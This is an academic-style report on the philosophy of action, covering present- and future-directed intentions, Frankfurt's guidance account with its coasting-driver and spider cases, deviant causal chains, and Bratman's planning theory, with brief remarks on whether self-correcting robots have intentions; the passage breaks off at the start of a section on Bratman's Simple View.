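# Present-directed intentions: what they do in controlling action, and when to attribute intentions to artificial agents

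## Intentions for now and intentions for later

A present-directed intention is an intention to do something now, which the agent has while doing it. A future-directed intention is an intention to do something later. Philosophers disagree about whether the present-directed intention contributes anything once the action is under way. The earlier plan, the agent's beliefs and desires, and the processes that move the body may already account for everything that happens. The same question comes up about computer programs that check and correct their own behaviour, which people readily describe as trying to do things.

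Suppose Ruth decides at breakfast to visit a colleague that afternoon. At three she walks down his corridor, mistakes the second door for his, sees somebody else's name on it and goes on to the third. She pulls the handle, but the door stays shut, so she pushes it and goes in. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie uses a similar case in *Conscious Intentions* (2015) to make the point that people act on beliefs that are often wrong or incomplete. Ruth got in even though she was wrong about where the office was and how to open the door.

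Ruth's decision at breakfast gave her a future-directed intention, which settled that she would go but left nearly everything else open. In the corridor she has a present-directed intention to visit him now. Her movements are a third element, made up of steps, a grip and a pull, with many small adjustments that she never notices. Any of these can occur without the others. Ruth might have kept her plan all morning and forgotten it at three. In Pacherie (2006), *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, a colleague knocks around noon and proposes lunch, and the person at the desk agrees and follows him to the cafeteria with no earlier plan. The same paper describes a smoker who reaches for a cigarette while puzzling over a convoluted sentence. On Pacherie's reading, the pack within reach triggers the movement, and no present-directed intention need be involved. If the smoker notices and decides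 to carry on, an intention then controls an action that it did not start.

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, rather than something that merely happens to it or in it. Ruth opens the door intentionally, but if she trips on the mat, she does not trip intentionally. Monitoring is comparing what is happening with what is meant to happen, as Ruth does when she reads the name on the door. Correction is changing behaviour under way to reduce a mismatch that monitoring has found. Both need a reference state, the state with which a control process compares the actual one. On a thermostat, it is the temperature that somebody has set. Candidates for the reference state in Ruth's case include being in the colleague's office, the door being open, and her hand being at a certain point on the handle. Much of the dispute is about which of these belong to her intention and which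 to some lower process.

The boundary of intentional action is not sharp, and a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends the harm. He does intend to pump, though, and the entry treats carrying out an intention as the core case from which the others derive.

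### Rival names, and a doubt about the distinction

This report uses Michael Bratman's terms "future-directed" and "present-directed" intentions. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, illustrates them with intending to start his car later today and intending to start it now. Other philosophers make nearly the same distinction in other terms. John Searle separates prior intentions from intentions in action, Myles Brand prospective from immediate intentions, and Alfred Mele distal from proximal intentions. Pacherie used Bratman's terms in 2006 but had switched to Mele's by Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), *Intentions*. She also adds a third level, motor intentions, which involve motor representations. These are representations in the movement system that specify how a movement should go, often outside awareness.

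The names differ slightly in meaning. Searle's intention in action is more detailed than the earlier one, since it includes how the arm goes up and how fast. Bratman also suspects that Searle has relabelled an older notion, the volition or act of willing. One of Searle's cases is an anaesthetised patient who wrongly thinks that he is raising his arm. Writers on volition had long used that case to argue that every intentional action involves an act of will, and Bratman finds no further argument in Searle for calling the act of will an intention.

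Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, makes the more radical argument that there is only one kind of intention here. Someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes, and who keeps track of time, will after ten minutes intend to raise it now. Brozzo sees no reason to count this as a second state, because the first has acquired the power to move the person. She also uses Brian O'Shaughnessy's case of a swimmer who decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday at six. She argues that Monday's intention cannot lapse when the swimmer enters the water, since without it the swimmer would climb into the friends' boat.

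Those who think present-directed and future-directed intentions differ in kind can answer that present-directed intentions are more specific. Brozzo replies with an example of Mele's. Wilma sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and starts running before she has settled on how to save him. Her intention is about as unspecific as a plan made a week ahead, but it still moves her to act. Brozzo instead proposes a hierarchy of intentions of a single kind, in which the intention to have a drink stands above the intention to drink champagne because one can have a drink by drinking champagne.

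Brozzo seems right that nobody should assume at the outset that there are two kinds of intention. Mylopoulos and Pacherie, who do accept several kinds, agree with her that the earlier intention stays in force during the act. But we can still ask what Ruth's intention does when she is at the door, whether it dates from breakfast or from a minute ago. "Present-directed" can therefore describe an intention by its role at a time and leave open whether the intention is new.

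### The causal theory, and the view that there is nothing extra to find

Wittgenstein asked what remains if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. The standard answer is the causal theory of action, which says that a movement is an action if suitable mental states cause it. In the early versions, by Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman, the causes are a belief and a desire. Suppose Ruth wants to get into the office and believes that pushing the door will get her in. Her push is an action because this desire and belief cause it. If somebody had shoved her against the door, it would also have opened, but her desire and belief would not have caused her movement. Many later versions include an intention among the causes.

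What counts as "suitable" is hard to define. Mylopoulos and Pacherie retell the story of John, who intends to get down on his knees to propose marriage. When he reaches his beloved, emotion makes him weak and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the result he intended, but he collapsed rather than knelt. The right sort of cause and a matching result are evidently not enough for action, so the theory also has to specify how the cause produces the result. Pacherie objects that belief-desire versions explain at best how an action begins, not how the agent guides it to completion. For Harry Frankfurt, the mark of action is the agent's guidance of a movement while it happens.

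On a more deflationary, reductive reading of the causal theory, acting with an intention is only a relation among a belief, a desire and a piece of behaviour. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives the example of someone raising an arm to signal for a cab. The person wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will signal for one, and this desire and belief cause the arm to go up. Saying that the person raised it with the intention of signalling means only that the desire, belief and behaviour are related in the right way. Bratman, who rejects this view, calls it the "glue theory". If it is correct, a present-directed intention has no role in controlling action beyond that of the related belief and desire.

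Davidson held such a view in 1963 but had given it up by 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he changed his mind because of intentions that nobody has yet begun to carry out. I may intend to write a book review before I have even opened the book, when there is no behaviour for the belief and the desire to be related to. If such a state can exist before the action, it would be odd to suppose that it vanishes when the action starts. Nearly every action takes time, and someone typing the first line of a review intends to write the last line much as they intended, the day before, to write the whole review.

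A reductionist can still say that the state before the action is a compound of beliefs and desires. Bratman has two answers. First, people sometimes settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires favor equally, so something else must distinguish the option they settled on. Second, someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. I find these answers fairly persuasive, but they are best suited to showing that there is a distinct state when people plan. They do not show that the state has any effect while someone is struggling with a stuck door. David Velleman raises a related objection, that many present-directed intentions are idle on Bratman's account, which explains intentions by their role in plans.

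### What intentions are supposed to do

Pacherie lists seven functions that philosophers have proposed for intentions. Bratman stressed the three served mainly before the act, and Brand and Mele added the four involved in the act itself.

| Function | When | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ending deliberation | Before | She stops asking herself whether to go |
| Prompting reasoning about means | Before | She looks up which floor he is on |
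| Coordinating | Before | She keeps three o'clock free, and he can count on her coming |
| Starting | During | At three she gets up from her desk |
| Sustaining | During | She carries on after the wrong door |
| Guiding | During | Her representation of the goal and the way there determines where she turns |
| Monitoring | During | She notices that the door has not opened, and pushes |

In Pacherie's list monitoring includes correction. The terms are worth keeping separate, because a system could detect an error and do nothing about it.

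The division into before and during is rough. Brozzo points out that a Channel swimmer who tires early may reconsider which stroke to use, and decide again, while still swimming. Monitoring can also cover more than the goal. Pacherie describes someone who wants to surprise a friend by arriving on time for once, finds that this would mean speeding madly through crowded streets, and gives up the idea. The driving was going as well as the traffic allowed, but the plan had a bad side effect. To recognise that as a reason for stopping, the driver had to connect the trip with other things he cared about.

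### A test for real work

Someone could accept that Ruth has a present-directed intention but deny that it performs any of the last four functions. To settle the matter, we can ask whether her action would have gone differently if the intention had been different or absent and everything else had stayed the same. If so, the intention helps control the action. "Everything else" includes her earlier plans, her beliefs and desires, her habits, the state of her muscles, and the door.

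Bratman's level options show how one might apply the test. Suppose Ruth has no plan for three o'clock and is equally drawn to the colleague's office and to the library further along the same corridor. She settles on the office. Seeing the wrong name on the second door now makes her look for the right one. If she had settled on the library, with the same beliefs and desires, she could have read the same name and walked past. If this description is fair, the intention supplied the reference state. A reductionist will suspect that she also acquired some new belief or a slightly stronger desire when she settled on the office, and the example does not rule this out.

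The test has to be applied to each function separately. Brozzo quotes O'Shaughnessy's remark about the swimmer: "[d]elete the intention at any point and the act fizzles out". If O'Shaughnessy is right, the intention sustains the swim, but it may not guide or monitor it. Cutting the current also stops a lift, although the current does not determine which floor the lift goes to. To show guiding and monitoring, we need cases in which a different intention would have led to a different path or a different correction.

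An action that goes smoothly is poor evidence for or against intentional control. Pacherie, following Frankfurt, holds that an action can be under intentional control even if the intention never intervenes, provided that it would have intervened if automatic corrections had fallen short. Finding out whether it would have means disturbing the action, or imagining doing so. Habit can also act as a backup for an intention. If Ruth visited this colleague every day at three, habit might take her to his door without any intention, and removing the intention would change nothing. That would not show that the intention did nothing on the days when she had one, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

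Some philosophers would reject the test outright. On the reductive view, intention is not a separate state that could vary while beliefs and desires stay the same. Another group, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state at all. For them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, to intend to walk home is already to be on the way to walking home, however little progress one has made. One can hardly remove the intention, so understood, and hold the action fixed.

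In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) notes that we distinguish between a robot's raising its arm and the arm's going up because somebody lifts it, much as we do with people. Searle explains the human difference by the person's intention, but he denies that computers have intentions. Hauser concludes that either robots have intentions after all, or intention is not what separates action from mere movement. Searle could avoid this choice by replying that the robot's arm-raising is an action only in a manner of speaking, but that reply is harder to defend if the robot notices that its arm has missed and tries again. If a present-directed intention only compares and corrects during an act, there is good reason to attribute one to such a robot. If it also involves giving up a goal because of the drawbacks of pursuing it, as the late driver did, then a robot that only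 corrects its aim lacks part of it.

The test is at least easier to run on a program, because an engineer can often replace a stored goal without changing the rest of the code, which nobody can do to Ruth. But too many things would pass, including a thermostat, since turning its dial with all else fixed changes how the heating behaves.

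## Frankfurt: acting as guiding a movement while it happens

In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Harry Frankfurt tries to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. Causal theorists draw this distinction by asking how a movement came about. Frankfurt accepts that actions, like other events, may have causes, but he denies that a movement needs a particular kind of causal history to be an action.

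One of his reasons is that causal theories make actions and mere happenings too much alike. Ruth's arm might follow the same path when she pushes her colleague's door as when somebody shoves her against it. On a causal theory, the two movements could be exactly alike while they last and differ only in what came before. Frankfurt thinks that something happens during the push that is missing from the shove. His other reason is about how people know that they are acting. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023), a student paper for a course taught by Frankfurt's critic Alfred Mele, quotes his complaint that if causal theorists were right, someone in the middle of an action could know that she was acting only by understanding how earlier conditions had caused her movement. But Ruth seems to know that she is pushing without investigating what caused her movement.

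Both complaints count most clearly against Davidson's 1963 theory. Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that Davidson needed an event to serve as the cause, so he chose the onset of a belief or desire, which may be over before the arm has moved far. Later causal theorists such as Brand and Mele hold that an intention keeps causing the movement until it is finished. They can agree with Frankfurt that the push and the shove differ while they happen, because Ruth's intention is at work in only one of them. They still disagree with him about whether the control has to come from a state such as an intention.

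### Purposive movement, and who guides it

Frankfurt begins with purposive movement, a wider class than action. A movement is purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise disturb it. He adds that whatever explains the disturbance must not also explain the adjustment. A marble knocked up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but its movement is not purposive, because the knock and the slope explain both the rise and the return. If a passer-by jostles Ruth's arm as she reaches for the handle, the jostle explains why her hand goes off course but not why it comes back. An independent mechanism must bring it back, and Frankfurt says that this mechanism guides the movement.

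For Frankfurt, an action is a bodily movement together with whatever makes up the agent's guidance of it. A movement guided by a mechanism inside the agent, rather than by the agent, is not an action. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The widening is purposive, since it compensates for the loss of light, but the person doesn't guide it as they guide the opening of their hands.

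According to Frankfurt, when we act, the activity of the mechanism is our guidance of the movement. We do not guide the movement by operating the mechanism, and we do not guide the mechanism's activity either. Di Nucci points out that if guiding were something further that the agent did, it would itself be an action, and the account would explain action in terms of action. So guidance has to be a form of control that an agent can have without doing anything to exercise it.

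Frankfurt also gives the example of a spider whose legs move as it walks along the ground. They could move in the same pattern if somebody had tied strings to them and was pulling. The spider moves its legs in the first case, but in the second the movement merely happens to it. This looks like the same contrast as the one between Ruth's push and the shove, in an animal that presumably never deliberates. Frankfurt concludes that the contrast cannot depend on capacities that only people have.

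Frankfurt therefore distinguishes action from intentional action. A movement is an action if the agent guides it, and an intentional action if the agent also intends to perform it, more or less deliberately or self-consciously. The walking spider acts, but the account doesn't imply that it acts intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly ranks the spider's purposeful or goal-directed activity above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. A theory of guidance could thus be right about the spider without settling what Ruth's present-directed intention adds.

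A causal theorist could ask, as *Lecture 12* of the course *Mind & Reality* does, whether we are sure that spiders have no intentions. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, treats the question as empirical and thinks it highly unlikely that arthropods have propositional intentions, the kind that could be the conclusion of practical reasoning. But he notes that Mele allows much simpler states to guide action, including image-like representations of where a limb is to go. If a spider has such states, a causal theory can accommodate the spider example. It is a stronger objection to theories on which every agent reasons or reflects.

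### The driver who does nothing

The best-known case in Frankfurt's essay is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt holds that the car's movement is still under his guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Frankfurt says the same of bodily movements. A reach can be under the person's guidance even if the mechanisms that would correct it never have to, because nothing pushes the hand off course.

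On this view, whether the driver is guiding the car depends partly on what would have happened if it had needed correcting. He has to be both ready and able to intervene. If he has fallen asleep, he is not ready, even if the brakes work, and if the steering has failed, he may be ready but cannot redirect the car. In either case the car may follow the same path as it would with an alert driver and working steering. To find out whether he was guiding it, we would have to see what happens when he needs to change course, for example to avoid a dog in the road.

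The coasting car is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's first objection to the causal theory. He objected that the theory makes actions and mere happenings alike in themselves, differing only in their causal histories. But a guided car and an unguided one can also move in the same way, differing only in whether a driver is ready to intervene. Frankfurt can fairly reply that the driver's readiness is present while the car coasts, whereas a causal history is already over, and that he counts the guidance as part of the action. This reply gives up the idea that the difference can be found in the movement itself.

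### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson raised the most famous problem for the causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. They cause the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but he doesn't let go on purpose. Like John's collapse in front of his beloved, this is a deviant causal chain, in which the right causes produce a fitting result in the wrong way.

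In the climber's case, the causal chain goes wrong between the mental states and the bodily movement, but it can also go wrong after the movement. In another standard example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man moved his finger on purpose, and his intention to kill led to the death, but not in anything like the way he meant.

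Frankfurt's account seems to handle the climber case well. If the rope had caught on his glove, a climber letting go deliberately would have shaken it free. The unnerved climber's fingers would have gone slack with the rope still hanging from them, because nothing was guiding the loosening. The movement was not purposive, so it cannot have been an action. Di Nucci finds the same lack of control in both cases, since the climber does not control the rope when it slips and the gunman does not control the pigs.

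The climber's wish to be rid of his partner complicates this account. If the rope had caught on his glove, he might have collected himself and pulled it free. It would then be true that he would have intervened if necessary, even though the slip was an accident. To get the right answer, we have to count only corrections made by the process that was actually loosening his hand, or by something already in place to correct it, and exclude a fresh decision made after the snag. Frankfurt's wording about the driver does not make that distinction. His account handles the climber better than Davidson's does, but it needs to specify the right kind of readiness, much as causal theorists need to specify the right kind of cause.

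Causal theorists have tried adding their own clause. Mele and Paul Moser require that the agent follow a plan contained in the intention. This excludes the gunman's case, because he planned for the bullet to kill his enemy and the pigs were not part of the plan. Di Nucci objects that one can always build a new accident around a more detailed plan. Suppose the gunman planned to hit his victim in the chest and does so, but she is wearing a bullet-proof vest, and the impact knocks her onto a knife. Adding details to rule out every such case would soon produce plans that nobody has. Even a perfect match between the plan and what happens may not be enough. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet travels exactly as he planned, but only because an invisible superhero grabs it halfway and steers it. In Di Nucci's view, Ian did not kill her.

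Markus Schlosser suggests instead that the mental states must cause the movement because of their content, meaning what they are about. On this view, the climber's nervousness has no such content, so his intention doesn't cause the movement in the required way. Di Nucci replies that the content mattered a great deal. The climber lost his nerve because he intended to let a man fall, and an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. This is a good point against Schlosser's formula as it stands. A causal theorist could still try a narrower one, which requires the content of the intention to determine how the movement goes from moment to moment, and not only whether the agent becomes nervous.

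That possibility also weakens the general argument that Di Nucci draws from these cases. He reasons that if control is necessary for action, then being caused by the right mental states is not sufficient, so the causal theory is false. This follows only if control is something more than being caused in the right way. Di Nucci concedes that our intuitions about control do not settle this, because a causal theorist may be able to account for them in another way. The climber case therefore shows that a theory of action has to explain control, but leaves open whether mental causes can explain it.

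### Guidance without an intention

Mele argues that the coasting driver, whom he calls Al, needs an intention after all. Unless Al wanted or intended something about the car's movement, he would have no basis for being satisfied with its speed and direction. It is then natural to say that Al coasts because he wants to, and to treat his wanting to as a cause of his coasting.

Di Nucci answers that Mele needed to show that we must attribute an intention to coast, but showed only that we may. Al might intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting does not interfere with that. He would then lack an intention not to coast, but this is different from intending to coast, and only an actual state could be a cause. Di Nucci also borrows an argument about omissions from Carolina Sartorio. She argues that a bystander who fails to jump in and save a drowning child fails because he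 did not form the intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If Al's coasting is likewise an omission to drive, then the lack of an intention explains it.

The reply succeeds against Davidson, whose theory requires a belief or desire about coasting under that description. It does less to show that guidance requires no psychological states at all. Al stands ready to intervene "if necessary", and something has to determine when intervention is necessary. A bend away from his house requires him to turn the wheel only if he is going home. Di Nucci himself says that an intervention would require at most some intention to get home. But that intention would then supply the reference state, even while Al does nothing. Di Nucci's claim that control is possible without psychological causes is best read as a claim that the agent needs no separate intention for each thing he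 controls.

In the spider's case, there may be no intention that supplies the reference state. Di Nucci suggests that the capacity to intervene could consist in dispositions, which an object can have without ever displaying them, as a glass can be fragile and never break. That would explain how guidance can exist while nothing is being corrected, but it would not by itself explain why the disposition is to correct towards one state rather than another.

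### Ready for what?

Mele has two further versions of the story, retold by Carter, and each challenges one half of Frankfurt's condition. In one, a mind-reading demon would have paralysed Al if he had decided to intervene. Al never decides to, and he coasts down the hill as before. Mele concludes that Al's coasting is an action even though he was in no position to intervene. In the other version there is no demon, but Al is reckless. He has decided to coast whatever happens and has no intention to intervene under any conditions. Mele takes this to be an action too, even though Al was not prepared to intervene.

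In response to the second case, Carter proposes that "prepared" means only that Al is able to stop the car. Reckless Al then counts as prepared, since his limbs and brakes work. But so does a passenger who could reach the handbrake, and the coasting is not the passenger's action. On a stronger reading, Al must have some desire or intention to step in if things go wrong. This excludes the inattentive passenger, but it brings back the psychological states that Frankfurt's followers hoped to do without.

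Part of the difficulty is that "intervene" can mean either keeping a movement on course or calling it off. Frankfurt's definition of purposive movement mentions only adjustments of the first sort. A reckless man determined to coast would presumably straighten the wheel if the car began to drift into a ditch, so he is prepared to intervene in the first sense. If he would not do even that, he is more like someone who has pushed off down a slide, where pushing off was an action and the descent is only its result.

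The demon resembles a device that Frankfurt invented in 1969, nine years before *The problem of action*, to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform some action, which in Di Nucci's version is killing Smith. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide to do it and then do it. But Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones seems fully responsible, although he would have killed Smith either way.

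Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this example conflicts with the guidance account. If Black had intervened, Jones could not have adjusted or stopped his own movements, so they would not have been under his guidance. Killing Smith would then have been Black's action, if anybody's, and not Jones's. That makes it false that Jones would have killed Smith either way, so the example no longer shows that he could not have avoided it. One might reply that Black could nudge Jones's decision and leave him to carry out the killing, as a passenger might grab the wheel just long enough to make the driver take an exit. Di Nucci answers that Jones was about to decide against the killing and would abandon it as soon as Black stopped intervening, so Black would have to continue, which amounts to taking over.

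That answer is less convincing. If Black thoroughly changes what Jones has decided, Jones need not want to turn back. He might aim, correct his aim and fire with as much control over his hand as any other killer. He would then be guiding a movement whose purpose Black had planted in him. We might hesitate to blame him and still accept that he acted. So Di Nucci has found a conflict if Black controls Jones like a puppet, as Frankfurt's talk of manipulating brain processes and nerves suggests, but perhaps not otherwise.

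The guidance account has more trouble with the version in which Black does nothing. He is ready to intervene and could do so very effectively, so by the standard of the coasting driver, the killing is under his guidance. Di Nucci accepts a similar consequence for a superhero who watches Ian's bullet and would have steered it if it had strayed. On his view, perhaps both the superhero and Ian have guidance, and both kill. This is hard to accept in general. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal is ready to intervene throughout the lesson, but the pupil is driving. Readiness to intervene may give someone some kind of control, and even a share of the blame, without making the movement their own.

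### Whose mechanism is it?

The mechanism that widens a person's pupils is part of that person, and so is the mechanism that steadies a reaching hand. Frankfurt says that only the activity of the second is the agent's guidance, but he does not explain the difference. Saying that the agent can be identified with the second mechanism only restates the distinction.

Several writers have tried to explain guidance by the agent's power to stop a movement. People can hold back a step directly, but they can change the width of their pupils only indirectly, for example by turning on a lamp. Nobody can simply give up breathing, but someone who breathes in every ten seconds on request can stop following that pattern. Cases where someone else produces the movement are harder. A physiotherapist is raising and lowering Ruth's arm, with a grip loose enough for Ruth to stop her at any time. Ruth is ready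 and able to intervene, yet the physiotherapist is the one moving the arm.

Frankfurt's definition can avoid this problem, because Ruth's power to stop the exercise does not keep it on course. If her arm dipped, the physiotherapist would correct it. But suppose Ruth is eager to help and would take over whenever the physiotherapist's grip slipped. Her relation to her arm would then be much like the driver's relation to his car, which gravity moves but which he would steer if he had to. If coasting counts as the driver's action, it is hard to say why the exercise would not count as Ruth's.

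Defining an action as a movement controlled by the one who makes it does not explain why the widening of Ruth's pupils is not an action. To say that Ruth makes her arm move when she raises it but does not make her pupils widen, we must already know which processes in her body count as her doing something. The definition does rule out the spider on strings and the case where the physiotherapist lifts Ruth's arm, since that action is the physiotherapist's. But it would also rule out the coasting, since gravity makes the car go, unless we say that the driver's action is to let it roll.

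Other proposals add a condition, such as that the agent must be in a position to know what she is doing. But Ruth knows that her arm is going up and down. Falvey gives the example of a man who means to make Irish Breakfast tea but is spooning Darjeeling into the pot. He could easily have read the tin, and he could stop at once, but he is not making Darjeeling intentionally. Bill Pollard proposes that habitual movements belong to the agent because they have become part of her nature, through a history of doing them without effort or deliberation. After years of weekly appointments, having her arm lifted might be like that for Ruth. Pollard plainly means habits of moving oneself, but this assumes the distinction between moving oneself and being moved, which the proposal was supposed to explain.

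Buehler instead looks for the agent's contribution in psychology. He holds that an account of guidance must separate what the whole individual does from what a subsystem does, as when the visual system computes edges or the motor system sets the bend of a finger. It must also separate states that guide an act from states that merely make it more likely. A resolution to eat more fruit may influence someone who is reaching for an apple, but it does not guide the hand's movement.

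Buehler's test case is visual attention. A macaque searching a bush for berries directs its attention from place to place, until a bright object at the edge of its view captures its attention. Buehler argues that the guided shifts differ in involving the central executive system, the set of functions by which the mind switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active and suppresses distractions. Much evidence connects these functions with search. Oh and Kim found that people searched a display more slowly when they had to hold the locations of four squares in memory. Lavie and colleagues found that people turned to distractors more often when they were generating random numbers or calculating while they searched.

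In a more directly relevant study by Olivers and Eimer, participants memorised a colour, then did a visual search and a test of their memory for the colour. The memorised colour tended to pull their attention during the search. This effect doubled when they could not predict which task would come first, and the experimenters proposed that people were then giving central resources to both goals. Buehler takes this to show how the executive system gives a goal its power over attention. It does show that, but the extra power in this experiment went to a colour that was interfering with the search. The result is therefore stronger evidence that executive control directs attention than that every use of executive control is guidance by the person.

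Still, unlike the others, Buehler's proposal explains, in terms that an experimenter can check, why we do not guide the widening of our pupils in dim light, at least if it happens without executive control. He offers the proposal first for the visual attention of primates, thinks it plausible for their other actions, and only conjectures that in other animals some central structure, perhaps not even a psychological one, plays a similar part. We therefore do not yet have much of an answer for the spider. One may also wonder why a system that coordinates the other systems should count as the individual, when it is one more system inside her. Buehler answers that it brings their work together in the service of the individual's goals. *Agency and Alienation* rejects the search for an agent among the workings of the mind, and recommends starting from the agent's place in the world she lives in.

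Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe also start with the whole person. They hold that an action is intentional when the agent has practical knowledge of it, meaning that she knows what she is doing and why without observing herself. Ruth knows in this way that she is crossing the corridor to reach a door, and going to the door to see her colleague. When the physiotherapist moves her arm, she lacks this knowledge and has to feel or see what her arm is doing. The view also fits the man with the wrong tea, because his mistake is in what his hands are doing, not in his understanding of what he is trying to do. It covers habits too, because people who button a shirt without thinking about it still know that they are getting dressed.

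The Anscombean account draws the line in the right place for Ruth, and it finds the difference in the action and not in its past, as Frankfurt demands. But it ties action to an agent's grasp of her own reasons, and Frankfurt used the spider to show that there is action without that grasp. It therefore looks more like an account of what he calls intentional action. To explain his wider class, which includes whatever the spider and Ruth have in common, we still need some way to distinguish the corrections an animal makes from those that merely happen inside it.

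## Bratman: intentions as parts of plans

Michael Bratman begins with people's ability to plan ahead, such as deciding on Thursday to fly home on Sunday. Spiders presumably cannot do this, whereas Frankfurt looked for something that people and spiders have in common. In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman warns that a theory built on what people share with cats and mice can make beliefs and desires look sufficient to explain any action. He allows that they may be sufficient for a cat. But people also make plans, and he argues that intentions are a distinct kind of mental state because of their role in planning.

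He therefore studies future-directed intentions first and works back to present-directed ones. He takes a hint from ordinary speech, in which it sounds odd to say that someone intends to start her car when she is already starting it. Bratman concludes only that we should not begin with present-directed intentions, not that they don't exist. Anscombe, by contrast, had begun with intentional action.

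Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance instead of waiting until the time comes to act. First, deliberation takes time and effort, and people often have little of either to spare at the moment of action. Deciding early lets them act on more careful thinking and means they don't have to weigh every option again at each moment. Second, early decisions help people fit their own activities together and coordinate with others.

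### One plan, from decision to taxi

In the section "Two teleological creation myths" of *Conscious Intentions*, Pacherie explains that, for Bratman, an intention commits an agent in two ways. Unless something unexpected happens, it will control what the agent does when the time comes. In the meantime, it shapes the agent's reasoning, since the agent treats the question of what to do as settled, works out the means, and rules out anything incompatible with the intention.

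Both appear in Bratman's example of his own trip. He is away from home and decides to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because he has not yet worked out how to get from his hotel to the airport. An afternoon limousine would take him there, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. He compares the remaining options, a cab and a bus, for speed, convenience and cost, just as someone without a plan might, and settles on, say, a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to get one. If he misses the first cab, he looks for another.

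Intending to take the limousine would have violated a norm of strong consistency, which requires that a person could carry out all her intentions together while all her beliefs were true. A second norm, means-end coherence, required Bratman to find some way to the airport. Under this norm, he must fill in his plan at least as far as he believes is necessary by now. He can leave the choice between cab and bus open on Thursday, but not late on Sunday afternoon. A third norm is stability, or resistance to reconsideration. If he kept reconsidering whether to fly on Sunday, his spouse could hardly arrange to meet him. Someone who breaks these norms is open to criticism as irrational, unlike someone who merely has conflicting desires.

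The missed cab is the story's clearest case of an intention correcting something under way. Bratman planned to be in a cab and is still on the pavement, so he tries again. The example does not show what steadies his arm as he waves.

### When to reopen a settled question

Suppose Bratman has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. If he comes to believe he cannot get in, he has to reconsider, because he cannot rationally intend what he believes he cannot do. If he discovers another reason to go, he need not reconsider. It is harder to say whether he should reconsider if the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money, or if he learns on the way that a string quartet is also playing that evening.

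Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, and saw no general reason to act on it once the view of the situation behind it turned out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the fact that reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans that depend on going to the theatre. Suppose the man who intends to go to the theatre would choose the quartet if he reconsidered, but would gain too little from the change to justify the trouble. It is then reasonable for him to go to the theatre, even though it would have been reasonable to choose the quartet if he were deciding from scratch.

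He cannot work this out every time, since deliberating about whether to deliberate also takes time and effort. People mostly rely on habits that determine which changes prompt them to think again. Bratman assesses these habits by how well they can be expected to satisfy the person's rational desires in the long run. If a habit is reasonable, it is reasonable to follow it on a particular evening, even if thinking again would have led to a better result.

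As with Ruth's choice between the office and the library, the intention seems to make a difference that beliefs and desires alone would not. Someone with the same information and tastes but no plan would choose the quartet. The intention helps sustain the trip to the theatre, but this does not yet show that the intention guides the trip.

Bratman mainly asks when people should stick to their intentions. Carruthers, in *The Will*, a piece on his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, offers an explanation of why they do. Signs of progress towards a goal feel good and obstacles feel bad, so people find it unpleasant to contemplate an option that would frustrate a goal they already have. Active intentions also direct attention and the search of memory, and attending to one thing suppresses its competitors, much as an active motor plan suppresses competing motor plans. A student who remembers that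 she meant to study starts to wonder where she left the textbook and becomes less tempted to play a video game.

This would make intentions persist whether or not they were worth keeping. The same mechanisms could protect a student's resolution to learn the wrong chapter. Carruthers also treats an intention as a high-level motor plan, so he can use findings about motor plans as evidence about intentions. Bratman would probably resist that step, since he denies that every representation that directs a movement is an intention. Carruthers himself thinks that much of what people call willpower is closer to emotional intelligence, because people often resist temptation by changing the situation or turning their attention elsewhere.

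Stability can also be a handicap when a person's surroundings change. Brent's (2018) review of *Rational and Social Agency*, a collection of essays on Bratman, discusses Elijah Millgram's example of a Jewish academic in 1930s Germany who has built his life around a university career and has to abandon it to escape. Millgram argues that stable plans suit agents in predictable surroundings, and that people often have to move from one way of life to another, prompted by feelings such as boredom or frustration. Bratman replies that some higher-level commitment, itself rather like a plan, must guide such a move, or its success would be a matter of luck.

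Another review of *Rational and Social Agency* suggests that a judgment that one has been getting things wrong could play this role instead of a plan. This seems plausible for the academic, who might have been carrying out all his plans successfully. Checking his progress against them would then not have shown him that he should leave.

### Two linked video games

Bratman gives the name "Simple View" to the natural idea that people intend to do whatever they do intentionally. On this view, Ruth cannot open her colleague's door intentionally without a present-directed intention to open it. The man who knowingly pumps poisoned water seems to be a counterexample, but the poisoning is a side effect of what he is trying to do. Bratman's argument against the view concerns a result that the agent is trying to bring about.

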